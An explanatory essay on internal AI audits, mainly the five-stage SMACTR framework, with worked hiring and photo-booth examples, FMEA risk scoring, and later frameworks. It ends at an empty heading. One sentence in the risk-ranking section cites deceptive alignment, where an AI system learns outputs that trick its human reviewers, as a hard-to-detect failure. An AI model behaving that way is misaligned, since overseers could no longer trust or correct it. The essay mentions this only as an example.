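# Internal algorithmic audits: how staged frameworks work, and whether their documentation changes AI practice

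## What an internal algorithmic audit is, and what would count as change

An internal algorithmic audit is a review of an AI system by people who work for, or report to, the organisation that builds or uses it. The reviewers check the system, and how the team built it, against a standard the organisation has accepted, which may be a law, an industry norm, or its own AI principles (the values it has declared for its AI). They tend to work in set stages and write or collect documents at each one.

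Suppose a company builds a model that ranks job applications for employers, whose recruiters read from the top of the list. The company's published AI principles commit it to avoiding unfair bias. In an internal audit, staff who did not build the model would check whether the model and the team's work on it meet that commitment.

### Audits, tests, impact assessments and certificates

Definitions of an audit differ more in wording than in substance. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) use a definition from a software standard of the engineering association IEEE, which describes an audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to applicable rules, plans and procedures. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) add that an audit must have a named target and serve accountability. A check of a particular company's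 ranking model would therefore qualify, but a general study of fairness in ranking algorithms would not.

Writers disagree more about how separate the auditor has to be. Birhane and colleagues accept employees as auditors if they are "operationally distinct" from the engineers. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it, and prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an evaluation. On either view, the engineers who built the hiring model cannot audit it.

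A test is only one part of an audit. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "evaluation" for the assessment someone runs on a model and "audit" for the formal process around it. Measuring how often the model's top ten candidates match the recruiters' own choices is a test. Auditors would want that number too, but they would also ask who decided that the model should imitate recruiters, and whether that decision fits the principle about bias. A system can pass every reliability test and still conflict with that principle. Raji and colleagues compare such a system to a power plant that produces steadily while it pollutes its surroundings.

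Before a system is deployed, the people conducting an impact assessment ask whom it may affect and how. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes impact assessments as looser and more open-ended than audits, though in practice much the same staff carry out both. An assessment of the hiring model might raise the concern that automated ranking discourages people with unusual careers from applying. If the company has no stated rule on that, an auditor has no standard to check the model against. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Article 27 of the EU's AI Act provides for such assessments by public bodies that use certain high-risk systems and by private firms that score people for credit or insurance.

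Certification ends in a verdict for outsiders. The AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, and such systems undergo a conformity assessment followed by a CE label. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how, in some cases, the assessment is done by a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by an EU member state. An internal audit usually produces a list of findings and an agreed list of fixes, called a remediation plan, and need not end in a pass or a fail.

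### Who has access, who pays and who sees the result

Outsiders can audit the hiring model too, with or without an invitation.

| | Who would do it | Who pays | What they can examine | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company's own audit staff | The company, through salaries | Code, training data, earlier versions, colleagues | Managers, seldom the public |
| Commissioned external audit | A consultancy or academics under contract | The company, through a fee | Whatever the contract allows | The company, which often controls publication |
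| Uninvited external audit | Journalists, academics or campaigners | Their employers, foundations or donors | Mostly outputs, or data they gather themselves | Usually the public |

Researchers define "internal audit" differently. Birhane and colleagues count any auditor under contract to the company as internal, including a hired consultancy. Others use three categories. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls an audit first-party if the company does it itself, second-party if a contractor does it, and third-party if the organisation doing it has no contractual tie to the company. A reader told that "an internal audit" found a problem therefore needs to check whether employees or consultants did the audit.

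Employees have much better access to the AI systems they audit than outside auditors do. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed people who work on AI audits. None of the first-party auditors, who audit their own employer's systems, reported lacking the access they needed, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. Each group had only 11 to 16 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is expected because outsiders can often query a finished model but cannot inspect its training data or earlier versions.

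However, when the same researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only four linked to any results, and several cited client confidentiality. Around 2021, two companies that sell hiring software had their products audited. HireVue, which sells candidate screening, hired the consultancy ORCAA, then put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Critics accused the company of misrepresenting the report's contents. Its competitor pymetrics let two academics, Wilson and Mislove, examine its code under contract, and the full method and results were published at a research conference. Critics still objected because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

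The same doubt applies more strongly to internal auditors. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit", and Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because organizations so rarely share the results externally.

### Principles without a procedure

By 2019, companies and governments had plenty of AI principles. Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 public-private initiatives that had issued them. Internal audits were proposed because the industry still lacked a way to check a particular product against a particular principle.

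For the hiring team, the principle "avoid unfair bias" does not specify which groups to compare, how large a gap is too large, or who may stop the launch. One test used in US employment practice is the four-fifths rule, which says that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group that does best. If the model shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 130 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 13%, and the model fails because the ratio is only 0.65. The team could also test whether the model rejects well-qualified men and well-qualified women at the same low rate, and a model can pass one of these tests while failing the other. Reid Blackman, who runs the ethics consultancy Virtue, told Costanza-Chock's team, "You can't be fair according to all metrics at the same time." Someone therefore has to choose a measure and record the reasons for choosing it.

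External audits did not fill this gap, mainly because they came late. Uninvited auditors need a system to query, usually a product already in use. The best-known example, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software, found very high error rates for darker-skinned women in systems that companies were already selling. In the hiring case, a journalist who spotted the 0.65 would probably do so after thousands of women had been rejected.

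Raji and colleagues therefore wanted to move the check into development, while a company can still redesign the product or drop it. Their framework, SMACTR, has five stages, each with its own required documents, or artefacts. They approvingly describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" because they think this supports audit integrity, the quality that lets people trust a result. They point to research on tax audits, where a fixed and vetted method helps persuade companies to respect the auditor's conclusions. An engineering team can dismiss one colleague's opinion more easily than the outcome of a procedure that every product goes through.

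### Model cards, datasheets and FMEA

Internal audits lean heavily on three kinds of document, none of them invented for auditing AI.

A model card is a short record, one or two pages in the original proposal, that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, ask developers to describe the model's intended uses, the uses it is unfit for, the data used to test it, and its performance for each group and combination of groups. To explain why combinations matter, they cite a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The judges found no discrimination because the company employed many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factory. A model card that reported a hiring model's results separately for sex and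 race could also hide discrimination against Black women.

A datasheet documents a dataset, as a model card documents a model. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its characteristics and test results. They ask why a dataset was created and how it is collected, cleaned, distributed and maintained, and they word the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. For the hiring model, the answers might reveal that "good candidate" in the training data means "person this employer hired between 2010 and 2020". Gebru and colleagues hope that the people who fill in a datasheet will reflect, and perhaps change what they are doing, so they oppose automating it. They do not offer the datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

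Both formats are popular. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) points to more than 2,000 citations for each and to the use of model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Only the Hugging Face evidence concerns adoption, meaning that organisations use the documents, because researchers can cite a format that no product team has filled in.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is much older. The US military developed it in the 1940s, according to the American Society for Quality's guide *FMEA*. A team lists what each part of a system is supposed to do, then every way it could go wrong, with the effects and causes. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual scoring method, in which the team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiplies the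 scores into a "risk priority number". By common convention, failures that are harder to notice score higher on detection. Suppose the hiring team fears that the model marks down applicants with career gaps. It might score this 8 for severity, 6 for likelihood and 7 for detection, which gives 336. A fault that garbles some uploaded files might score 4, 5 and 2, which gives 40, so the team would deal with the career gaps first.

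ASQ warns that FMEA scores become unreliable when data are scarce, and a team assessing a new model has little data on failures that have not happened yet. In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of no one who had applied FMEA to ethical risks in large-scale AI products. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents an adapted version that covers organisational causes, such as unclear lines for escalating a problem, as well as faults in data and models. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) applies a related technique to recruitment. The researchers interviewed staff at a machinery company and a public university to reconstruct their hiring processes, then looked for points where unfairness could enter.

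### Five steps from a document to less harm

Model cards, datasheets and FMEA tables are all paper. To count as a change in practice, a decision, a system or a way of working has to differ because of the audit. It helps to split the path from paper to benefit into five steps:

1. Someone produces a document.
2. A person with authority reads it.
3. A decision changes.
4. The system or the working process changes.
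5. Harm falls.

Each step can succeed while the next one fails. The audit team may write an excellent report on the hiring model, with the ratio of 0.65 on its first page, and file it in a shared folder. If the head of product, who alone can delay the launch, never opens it, the company can still truthfully announce that it audited the model.

A head of product may read the audit report closely, agree with it, and still launch on schedule because a large client expects delivery in March. In the 2022 survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes to an AI system that nobody then made, and 65% said that the organisations they audited would not commit to fixing problems within a set time. The first figure is the share of auditors who had seen this happen at least once, not the share of recommendations that companies ignore.

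Suppose instead that the head of product postpones the launch and orders the engineers to retrain the model. The launch decision has changed, but the engineers, short of time, retrain the model on a slightly larger sample of the same past hiring decisions, close the ticket and ship a model that behaves as before. Organisational sociologists call this separation between formal procedure and daily work "decoupling".

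The fourth step can also succeed without the fifth. Suppose the engineers fix the model properly, and it now shortlists 170 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men. The ratio is now 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But recruiters interview only the first twenty people on each list, and the women the new model added are near the bottom, so the employer hires as few women as before. Auditors who examined only the model would record a success. They would have to follow applicants through to job offers to see that nothing had improved for the women.

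The order can vary. If Gebru and colleagues are right that filling in a datasheet prompts reflection, an engineer doing so may notice the skewed hiring records and replace them before any manager reads the datasheet. Changes can also happen for reasons unrelated to the audit. If the company retrains its model a month after the auditors report, but a week after a rejected applicant sues, the audit may have contributed a lot or nothing. Finding out which requires either a comparison with similar unaudited teams or good access to the people who made the decision.

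Researchers also differ in what they accept as an effect. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, law firms and others. They deliberately used a broad definition of effect that included media coverage of a neglected harm, but still found that audits led to the desired accountability only some of the time. Under the five steps, coverage of the hiring model would not count until it led someone at the company to decide differently.

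## The five-stage framework of 2020, step by step

Raji and colleagues presented SMACTR in January 2020 at a conference in Barcelona on fairness and accountability in computing. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. SMACTR stands for scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. The documents that the auditors write and gather during the audit become the audit report.

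The paper demonstrates SMACTR on two hypothetical projects rather than in a real audit. Both projects belong to Company X, an invented large consultancy that builds AI systems for clients and has adopted five AI principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client, a photo-booth firm named Happy-Go-Lucky, wants a camera that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool for child-abuse screening, similar to real tools that researchers had already studied at length. Two invented cases can only illustrate how the procedure should run, though Raji and colleagues call it "validated".

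| Stage | What the auditors do | Main artefacts | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and likely effects | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment | Auditors |
| | | Product requirements document; statement of AI principles | Product team |
| Mapping | Interview staff, chart who does what, start the FMEA | Stakeholder map; system map; interview report | Chiefly auditors |
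| | | FMEA | Auditors with the product team |
| Artefact collection | Check which documents exist and chase the missing ones | Audit checklist | Auditors |
| | | Model cards; datasheets | Product team |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank the risks | Test results; ethical risk analysis chart | Auditors |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles | Final risk analysis; summary report | Auditors |
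| | | Remediation plan; design history file | Both |

### Scoping

The product team first gives the auditors a product requirements document, which sets out what the client wants, and a statement of the principles that apply. The auditors do little work on the system itself at this stage. They look for similar products, inside the company or at its competitors, whose problems might recur, and then write two documents of their own.

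The ethical review covers whom the system is likely to affect and whether the idea fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues also want an internal ethics board to review the proposal and record its views. They insist on hearing from independent experts and marginalised groups, because developers often cannot identify their own assumptions. They also suggest that people write down a preliminary judgement and then ask themselves whether they might regret it.

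In the social impact assessment, the auditors list how the system could affect people's lives, from their health to their property rights, and judge how much the setting would worsen each harm. For the photo booth, Raji and colleagues expect nothing worse than inconvenienced, excluded or dissatisfied customers. A child-abuse model that works badly could contribute to a child's death or a family's separation. The client for the child-abuse model could also fit it into its work in many more ways, and the auditors have to consider each one.

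### Mapping

Next, the auditors find out who built what. They map the development process and the people involved, with contact details for each person. They also write an overview of the engineering, which matters most when several models feed into one product, and read any surviving documents from earlier versions. This gives the company a record if someone later asks who was responsible for a particular choice.

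Much of this stage consists of interviews, in a style borrowed from ethnography. Raji and colleagues justify them by citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that decisions which are each correct in their own narrow context can combine into a failure. In the photo-booth project, an engineer might choose a dataset because it already has labels for smiling, and a designer might separately decide that a smile should trigger the shutter. Both choices are sensible, but together they may mean that a customer who does not smile in the expected way gets no picture.

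Interviewers also ask why the team chose its measures of success. In an invented example, the child-abuse tool screens 10,000 reports, of which 200 concern children in serious danger. A strict setting flags 600 reports, including 140 of the 200, while a looser setting flags 1,500, including 180 of the 200. The looser setting finds 40 more children in serious danger but also sends investigators to 860 more families where no child is. An engineer cannot settle that choice by improving accuracy, and Raji and colleagues say that nobody can make it without first stating the organisation's values.

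The auditors also start the FMEA, the list of possible failures, at this stage. For the child-abuse tool, the entries come from the two kinds of error. False alarms overwhelm staff and may break up families that could have recovered, while missed cases leave children in danger. For the smile detector, Raji and colleagues list the customers it excludes "by design": people with autism, people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less usual, and people who want a different sort of picture. Before running any tests, the auditors find that even a perfectly accurate detector would exclude these customers, since it would not photograph someone who is not smiling.

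An FMEA at this point can only be a first draft, because the method starts from the components and so requires a fairly detailed design. NASA describes the method as "bottom-up", and its guidance therefore allows for only a preliminary software FMEA during early design work.

### Artefact collection

The auditors then go through a checklist of documents the product team should have produced to find out which ones exist. Some will be scattered across teams and others will be missing. In some companies, the auditors can order a team to write the missing ones. Otherwise, the auditors may have to write them, which helps the audit but loses most of the benefit Gebru and colleagues hoped for when they asked dataset creators to reflect as they wrote.

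For the smile detector, Raji and colleagues reuse the sample model card from Mitchell and colleagues' original proposal. From the card, they identify the possible misuse that someone might treat a smile as proof that a person is happy. They also fill in a hypothetical datasheet for the training data, CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 face photographs labeled for 40 attributes, including smiling.

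That datasheet swaps the skin-type labels for CelebA. Raji and colleagues report that 14.2% of the faces are lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, but their source, a survey of face datasets called *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues at IBM, 2019), gives 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. The figures for sex and age match the source, with 58.1% of the faces female and 77.8% belonging to people aged 45 or younger. The published skin-type figures should have looked odd to anyone who knew the field, because lighter faces are the majority in all eight datasets for which Merler and colleagues give skin type.

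The error matters because later stages depend on this datasheet. One remedy in the example is to add more pictures of the groups that CelebA underrepresents. A team that trusted the datasheet would collect more lighter-skinned faces and worsen the imbalance it was trying to correct. Inexperience can't explain the error, since Mitchell and Gebru, who led the original work on model cards and datasheets, both co-wrote the SMACTR paper. An auditor with a checklist would have ticked the box for "datasheet" because one exists, but finding the error requires comparing the datasheet's numbers with their source.

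Merler and colleagues warn that researchers classified skin type differently across datasets, so "darker" in CelebA may not match "darker" elsewhere. The auditors also can't tell from separate totals for age and skin type how many people fall into both groups. If the two were unrelated in CelebA, about 3% of the pictures, some 6,400, would show a darker-skinned person over 45. The real number could be much lower, so the auditors would need to count.

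### Testing

The auditors use the FMEA to decide what to test first. Most of the tests are adversarial, meaning that the testers choose inputs they expect to cause problems. For the smile detector, Raji and colleagues suggest altering pictures to confuse the model. A tester might take a photograph that the model classifies correctly and make the face look thirty years older without changing the smile. If the model no longer detects a smile, age is probably the reason. For the child-abuse tool, the testers would invent a range of profiles and vary details that tend to correlate with race or income, such as postcode, to see whether the risk score changes.

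The auditors also check the projects against each principle. Both projects put privacy at risk, one because it uses records about children and the other because it uses images of faces, which are biometric data. In the example, the tests then show that the smile detector performs worse for some underrepresented groups, which threatens the fairness principle. Raji and colleagues give no error rates because the detector is hypothetical.

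The auditors then estimate how likely each failure is from how often it occurred during adversarial testing. This step is weak because testers who look for failures will find more of them than ordinary customers would encounter. If 30 out of 100 specially altered photographs defeat the smile detector, the auditors learn that the failure is real and something about what causes it, but not whether it will affect one customer in five or one in five hundred. To estimate that, they would need a random sample of customers, or at least of photographs of similar people.

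### Ranking the risks

In their ethical risk analysis chart, Raji and colleagues rate each risk high, mid or low based only on its severity and likelihood. This is simpler than classic FMEA, which multiplies severity, likelihood (or "occurrence") and detection. The severity judgement comes from the social impact assessment and the interviews, and the likelihood judgement from the tests.

The table applies both methods to the photo booth. The scores are invented, and a high detection score again means the failure is hard to notice.

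| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Severity × occurrence | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera ignores many older customers' smiles | 5 | 7 | 8 | 35 | 280 |
| The booth keeps face images it should delete | 8 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 144 |
| The camera fires while the customer is talking | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 32 |

Both methods rank the failure affecting older customers highest, but they differ on the other two. Without the detection score, keeping people's face images ranks level with taking a bad photograph. Raji and colleagues do not give a rule for combining the two ratings, but most teams would probably call both risks "mid", since each is high on one measure and low on the other. The classic score separates them widely because a customer notices a bad photograph at once, whereas the stored images might go unnoticed for years.

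Other adaptations of FMEA to AI keep the detection score for this reason. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) includes a worked example from medical imaging, in which one fault gets a detection score of 3 because staff would easily recognise its output as wrong, and another gets 10 because they would probably miss it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a more extreme example, deceptive alignment, in which training rewards an AI system for outputs that trick its human reviewers. This failure is catastrophic but unlikely, and it ranks near the top of the list because reviewers have almost no chance of noticing it. On a chart of severity and likelihood alone, it would rank among much more ordinary problems.

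*Quantifying Uncertainty in Risk Assessment using Fuzzy Theory* (2020) criticizes the longer formula for treating its three factors as equally important, which is often unrealistic. If two failures are equally easy to notice, one with severity 10 and occurrence 1 gets the same score as one with severity 1 and occurrence 10, so a very rare death ranks equal to a constant nuisance. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) explains that scales also differ between companies and even between projects, so people outside the team can't tell what a score of 280 means. Some scales suit AI badly. The medical scale gives its highest occurrence rating to any failure that happens more than 5% of the time, so a smile detector that missed one customer in ten would get the same rating as one that missed half of them.

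A team knows little about a new model, so rating each failure at one of three rough levels is arguably more honest than multiplying three guesses. The auditors could keep these levels and also note who would notice each failure and how soon.

Neither method helps with a failure that nobody has listed. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) includes FMEA among its recommended practices but warns that a bottom-up method cannot detect complex, system-level ethical failures. Raji and colleagues recognize this limit and want auditors to supplement the risk analysis with open "what if" questions. They also mention the criticism that governance based purely on risk failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis.

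### Reflection

In the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles from the scoping stage and finalise the risk analysis. They present their findings to management and the product team. Auditors and engineers then write a remediation plan together, covering the problems the engineers can fix.

For the photo booth, Raji and colleagues suggest several changes:

- Company X trains a new version of the model on more varied faces.
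- The team treats a smile as a good pose for a photograph, and does not infer that the customer is happy.
- The smile trigger is off by default, and customers turn it on from the screen if they want it.
- The booth displays a notice about how it stores face images and asks for consent.

Once the team has met these conditions, Company X could confidently approve the product.

The opt-in screen probably does more good than the retraining. Retraining on extra pictures of older or darker-skinned people should help customers whose smiles the model misses, but it doesn't help someone who prefers not to smile. With the trigger off by default, that customer can presumably press a button like everyone else. The auditors found this remedy by asking in the mapping stage who might be left out, and they would not have found it by measuring error rates.

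Raji and colleagues write that the child-abuse project might instead stall, or that Company X might cancel it, while people look further into the ethics of the idea and whether the team can carry out the mitigation plan. They do not name a test result that would settle these questions. The same five stages can therefore lead to a short list of fixes for one client and a refusal for the other, and the scoping documents already show much of the difference.

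The auditors finish with a summary report, which condenses a much larger collection, the algorithmic design history file.

### What came from aircraft, medical devices and finance

The design history file comes from the medical device industry. US rules require device makers to document every step of a design, including its inputs, outputs, reviews, verification and changes. The file also contains a risk assessment that the maker has to update as new risks appear. In the algorithmic version, a company keeps all the audit documents with the development records so someone can later reconstruct the important decisions. For the smile detector, the file would hold the client's request, the interview notes, the datasheet, the test results and the reasons for retraining.

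Such a file could reveal whether the engineers had already planned to retrain the model before the auditors arrived, though a company has no duty to show an internal file to outsiders.

The medical rules have changed since 2020. A new US quality regulation, which took effect on February 2, 2026, brought them closer to the international standard ISO 13485. Inspectors used to begin with a firm's record of corrective actions and now begin with its risk file, according to *What auditors actually look for in software documentation*, an article from Greenlight Guru, which sells software to device makers.

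The framework also takes the idea of intended use from medicine. A deep brain implant faces much stricter controls than a tongue depressor because of what doctors use each one for. Raji and colleagues point out that the same image-recognition algorithm might identify cats or tumours, and that its risks depend on which. They also recommend the medical practice of recording a patient's social circumstances as a model for assessing the people an AI system will affect.

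"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" takes three tools from aerospace: failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the design checklist, and traceability, which lets engineers follow each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. The paper warns that people can fill in a checklist without thinking, and recommends open questions over yes-or-no ones. Traceability is harder to apply to AI. An aircraft engineer can point to the component that satisfies a requirement, but nobody can point to the numbers inside the model that make the photo booth work for customers of every age. At best, the team can trace that requirement to the choice of training data and to a test.

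The framework's idea of the auditor's standing in a company comes from finance. Internal financial auditors generally have unrestricted access to people and records, and the head of their own department decides how much evidence they need. They gained this position slowly. When companies began to computerise their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand, "around the computer". Companies built controls into the systems themselves only after a fraud scandal and new legislation in the 1970s pushed them to do so.

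SMACTR lacks the legal backing that audits have in these industries. Regulators require aircraft and device makers to keep their files, and US financial auditors work under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal audits in such industries are only one part of a wider system of required checks. Company X adopts SMACTR voluntarily and can drop it at any time. Its engineers also work differently. Aerospace and medical teams tend to fix their requirements in advance and document each step, whereas most AI teams work in fast cycles and may have changed the model again by the time an auditor has described it.

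### What the design leaves open

Raji and colleagues say they do not cover which systems a company should audit, though they consider that choice equally important. They leave it to each organisation, along with the choice between a full audit and a lighter one. A company could therefore run all five stages on a low-risk system, such as a photo booth, and not audit a higher-risk one, such as a child-abuse screening tool.

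One possible answer is to match the depth of the audit to the risk. Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, describe seven levels of auditor access, which they call "phases". At the lowest level, the auditor works from a checklist without access to the model. At the highest, the auditor knows everything the developers know, including the training data, the architecture and the learning process. Akula and Garibay think a checklist may be enough when the stakes are low. Under their scheme, the photo booth might need little more than a checklist, while the child-abuse tool would need close to full access.

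SMACTR also lacks a threshold for acceptable performance. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal the results for different groups must be. They reply that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and that people working on ethics could develop something similar. In aviation, by contrast, the maximum failure probability for a critical system is one in a billion per hour of use.

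Suppose the smile detector catches 96% of smiles from customers aged 45 or younger and 90% from older ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule, although that rule concerns hiring and does not apply here. But the model misses 4% of younger customers' smiles and 10% of older customers' smiles, so older customers are two and a half times as likely to have a smile missed. Both comparisons are correct, so an audit team that has not chosen one in advance can pick whichever supports launching on schedule.

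Some auditors deal with this by setting the measure and the target before they test. ORCAA, the consultancy that audited HireVue, compares the task to designing an aircraft cockpit, where someone must decide which dials the pilot needs. It begins by writing sentences in a standard form, each identifying an outcome that would be a problem if it were worse for a particular group. For the photo booth, one might be "It would be a problem if customers over 45 had to wait longer for the camera to fire." *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides for a California Assembly committee, sets out the same approach in three steps: identify the harms, define the metrics, and set the targets. A target may be absolute or relative to another group, and may change over time. The slides also distinguish results that should trigger a warning from those that should make someone intervene. This approach does not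 determine the right target for the photo booth, but it requires someone to write one down before the result is known.

The paper is also vague about who can stop a launch. Raji and colleagues write that an audit can inform a decision to abandon a product, and that auditors should identify the people with the power to respond, but they do not give auditors a veto. In their example, Company X approves the photo booth and may cancel the child-abuse tool, but they do not specify who at the company makes either decision. This omission is awkward for a consultancy, which is paid to deliver what the client ordered. If the manager who signed the contract also decides whether to launch, the auditors can do little more than advise.

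Finally, Raji and colleagues name no one to check that the engineers carried out the remediation plan. Auditors and management may review the plan, and the paper recommends further adversarial testing of products already on sale as good practice. But nobody in the example is assigned to test the retrained smile detector or to visit a booth and check that the trigger is off by default. Other fields assign this work explicitly. At NASA, the team that audits a software project enters every fault in a tracking system and follows each one until someone has closed it. Internal Auditor's *On the Frontlines Are Your Corrective Action Plans SMART* likewise recommends continuous tracking to corporate auditors.

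These gaps are in the steps that turn documents into benefits. SMACTR gives detailed guidance on how to produce documents and fairly good guidance on who should contribute to them. It gives little guidance on how managers should make unwelcome decisions, and even less on how engineers should carry them out.

### How later frameworks differ

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapted SMACTR for medicine. Other researchers moved further from the original by changing who did the audits, how often they took place, or what access auditors had.

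*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit for outsiders to rely on. The auditor begins with scoping, as in SMACTR, through a questionnaire or interviews with the company's staff. After that, the two procedures differ. The company submits evidence that it meets a fixed set of criteria, such as the requirements of a regulation, and the auditor examines that evidence. If the company claims to have tested for bias, the auditor may ask its staff to demonstrate the calculation. The auditor then publishes a report, and the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed or failed. Auditors do not have to invent a standard, because the regulation supplies one, but they lose most of the freedom they would have under SMACTR to ask whether the product is a good idea.

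An audit before launch also describes a system that may soon change. *AuditMAI* (2024) proposes four steps for continuous auditing: scoping, setup, artefact collection, and analysis with reporting. In setup, the additional step, the auditors arrange how the evidence will reach them. Ideally, software then collects most of it automatically, and when one audit ends another can begin. For a smile detector that its makers retrain every month, this is more realistic than monthly rounds of interviews, but it would miss what the interviews found. An automatic log can record that accuracy for older customers fell in March, but it is unlikely to record that some people do not want to smile.

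In 2026, engineers working on self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots expanded the part of the process that deals with risk. *The ML FMEA in Action* organises FMEA around the stages of building a machine-learning system. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and looks for hazards in the whole system before examining any component. This addresses the old complaint that a bottom-up method misses system-level failures, and it resembles SMACTR's scoping stage. The paper also adds a step for constructing the ground truth, the answers that a model learns to treat as correct. In the photo-booth case, that step would lead someone to ask who decided which faces in CelebA were smiling. The paper keeps all three classic scores, with new criteria suited to machine learning.

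SMACTR assumes a product has a known purpose, which is harder to assume of a large language model that people use for thousands of different tasks. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends auditing such models one use at a time, starting with the highest-stakes uses. This approach suits a bank using a language model in its complaints department, but is less useful to the company that trained the model because it cannot list all the uses in advance.

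SMACTR also assumes that the company cooperates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes a study of the social network X done without that cooperation, by outside researchers who had only part of its code. They present their method as a complement to SMACTR. Internal auditors would map the system and collect the missing documents, but these researchers instead compiled an inventory of dead ends, the points they could not trace further because the company had not disclosed its settings or because only its engineers could answer their questions.

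## Arguments for and against expecting a procedure to produce change

The case that Raji and colleagues make for internal audits has four premises:

1. A fixed procedure makes the auditors' findings credible.
2. People act on findings they consider credible.
3. Employees can see problems that outsiders cannot.
4. Changing a product before launch costs less than changing it afterwards.

If all four premises hold, a company that audits its AI systems before launch should have better systems. Raji and colleagues give some support for each premise, mostly from other industries, but did not test any of them in a real AI audit.

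### Does a fixed procedure make findings credible?

The main support for expecting a procedure to produce change comes from tax audit research, in the form of international surveys of tax compliance. Raji and colleagues cite Faizal and colleagues (2017) on perceptions of justice, trust and tax compliance in Malaysia, and Murphy (2003) on procedural justice, the idea that people will accept even a decision that goes against them if they think the process behind it was fair and thorough.

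A survey can show that taxpayers who trust the process also comply more, but it can't easily show that the process made them comply. The bigger problem with comparing tax audits to internal algorithmic audits is enforcement. A company that rejects a tax auditor's finding risks a penalty from the state, while an engineering team that rejects an internal auditor's finding may face no formal penalty.

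Raji and colleagues also draw on finance, where people dismissed audit results if they sensed that the auditors were dishonest or secretive about their methods. This is good evidence that distrust can make an audit ineffective, but it doesn't show that trust is enough to make anyone act on the results.

A set procedure is also a weaker check than it seems on the auditors' own interests, which they share with their employer. It makes skipping a stage harder, but the auditors still choose whom to interview, what to test and how severe each risk is. An auditor who wants a promotion can complete all five stages of SMACTR and rate a risk "mid" that deserved "high". Raji and colleagues ask auditors to be mindful of their own biases and the organisation's, which is sensible but a weak safeguard. A stronger one is to change who picks and pays the auditor, as researchers did in a trial with pollution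 auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Believing a finding and launching anyway

Raji and colleagues are tentative about whether people act on credible findings. They write that the thoroughness of the process "will hopefully engage the trust of audit targets".

Suppose the head of product fully accepts the auditors' finding that the hiring model shortlists women at 0.65 times the rate of men. Delaying the launch would lose a $500,000 contract. The head of product estimates a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $4 million, which is an expected cost of $200,000, and so launches on time. A more rigorous audit would not change this decision, because the head of product already accepts the finding. The calculation leaves out the losses of the women the model rejects, who bear most of the harm.

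If a court could later obtain the written report and see that the company knew about the problem, however, the head of product might raise their estimate of the chance of losing a lawsuit to 15%. The expected cost would then be $600,000, making delay the cheaper option. But the same legal risk also gives the company a reason to keep findings vague or not write them down.

These numbers are invented, but most auditors in the 2022 survey had recommended at least one change that nobody made.

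### Access without publication

Employees see more than outsiders, and this is the hardest of the four premises to dispute. Companies often protect training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets. Someone with access to both can trace a gap in performance to its cause and work with the product team on a fix.

An internal audit helps only while the company is willing to act on the findings. A journalist who finds the 0.65 ratio can publish it, and the company then has to answer to customers and regulators. An employee who finds it reports to a manager, and if the manager does nothing, the employee usually has no other option except whistleblowing.

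Raji and colleagues reply that internal audits complement external ones because they produce documents that third parties can use. But the company decides which documents to release. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) distinguish documentation from transparency for this reason in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*. A company can document a system completely and release nothing, or release a document that omits the most relevant details its staff recorded.

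### Cheap changes and tight deadlines

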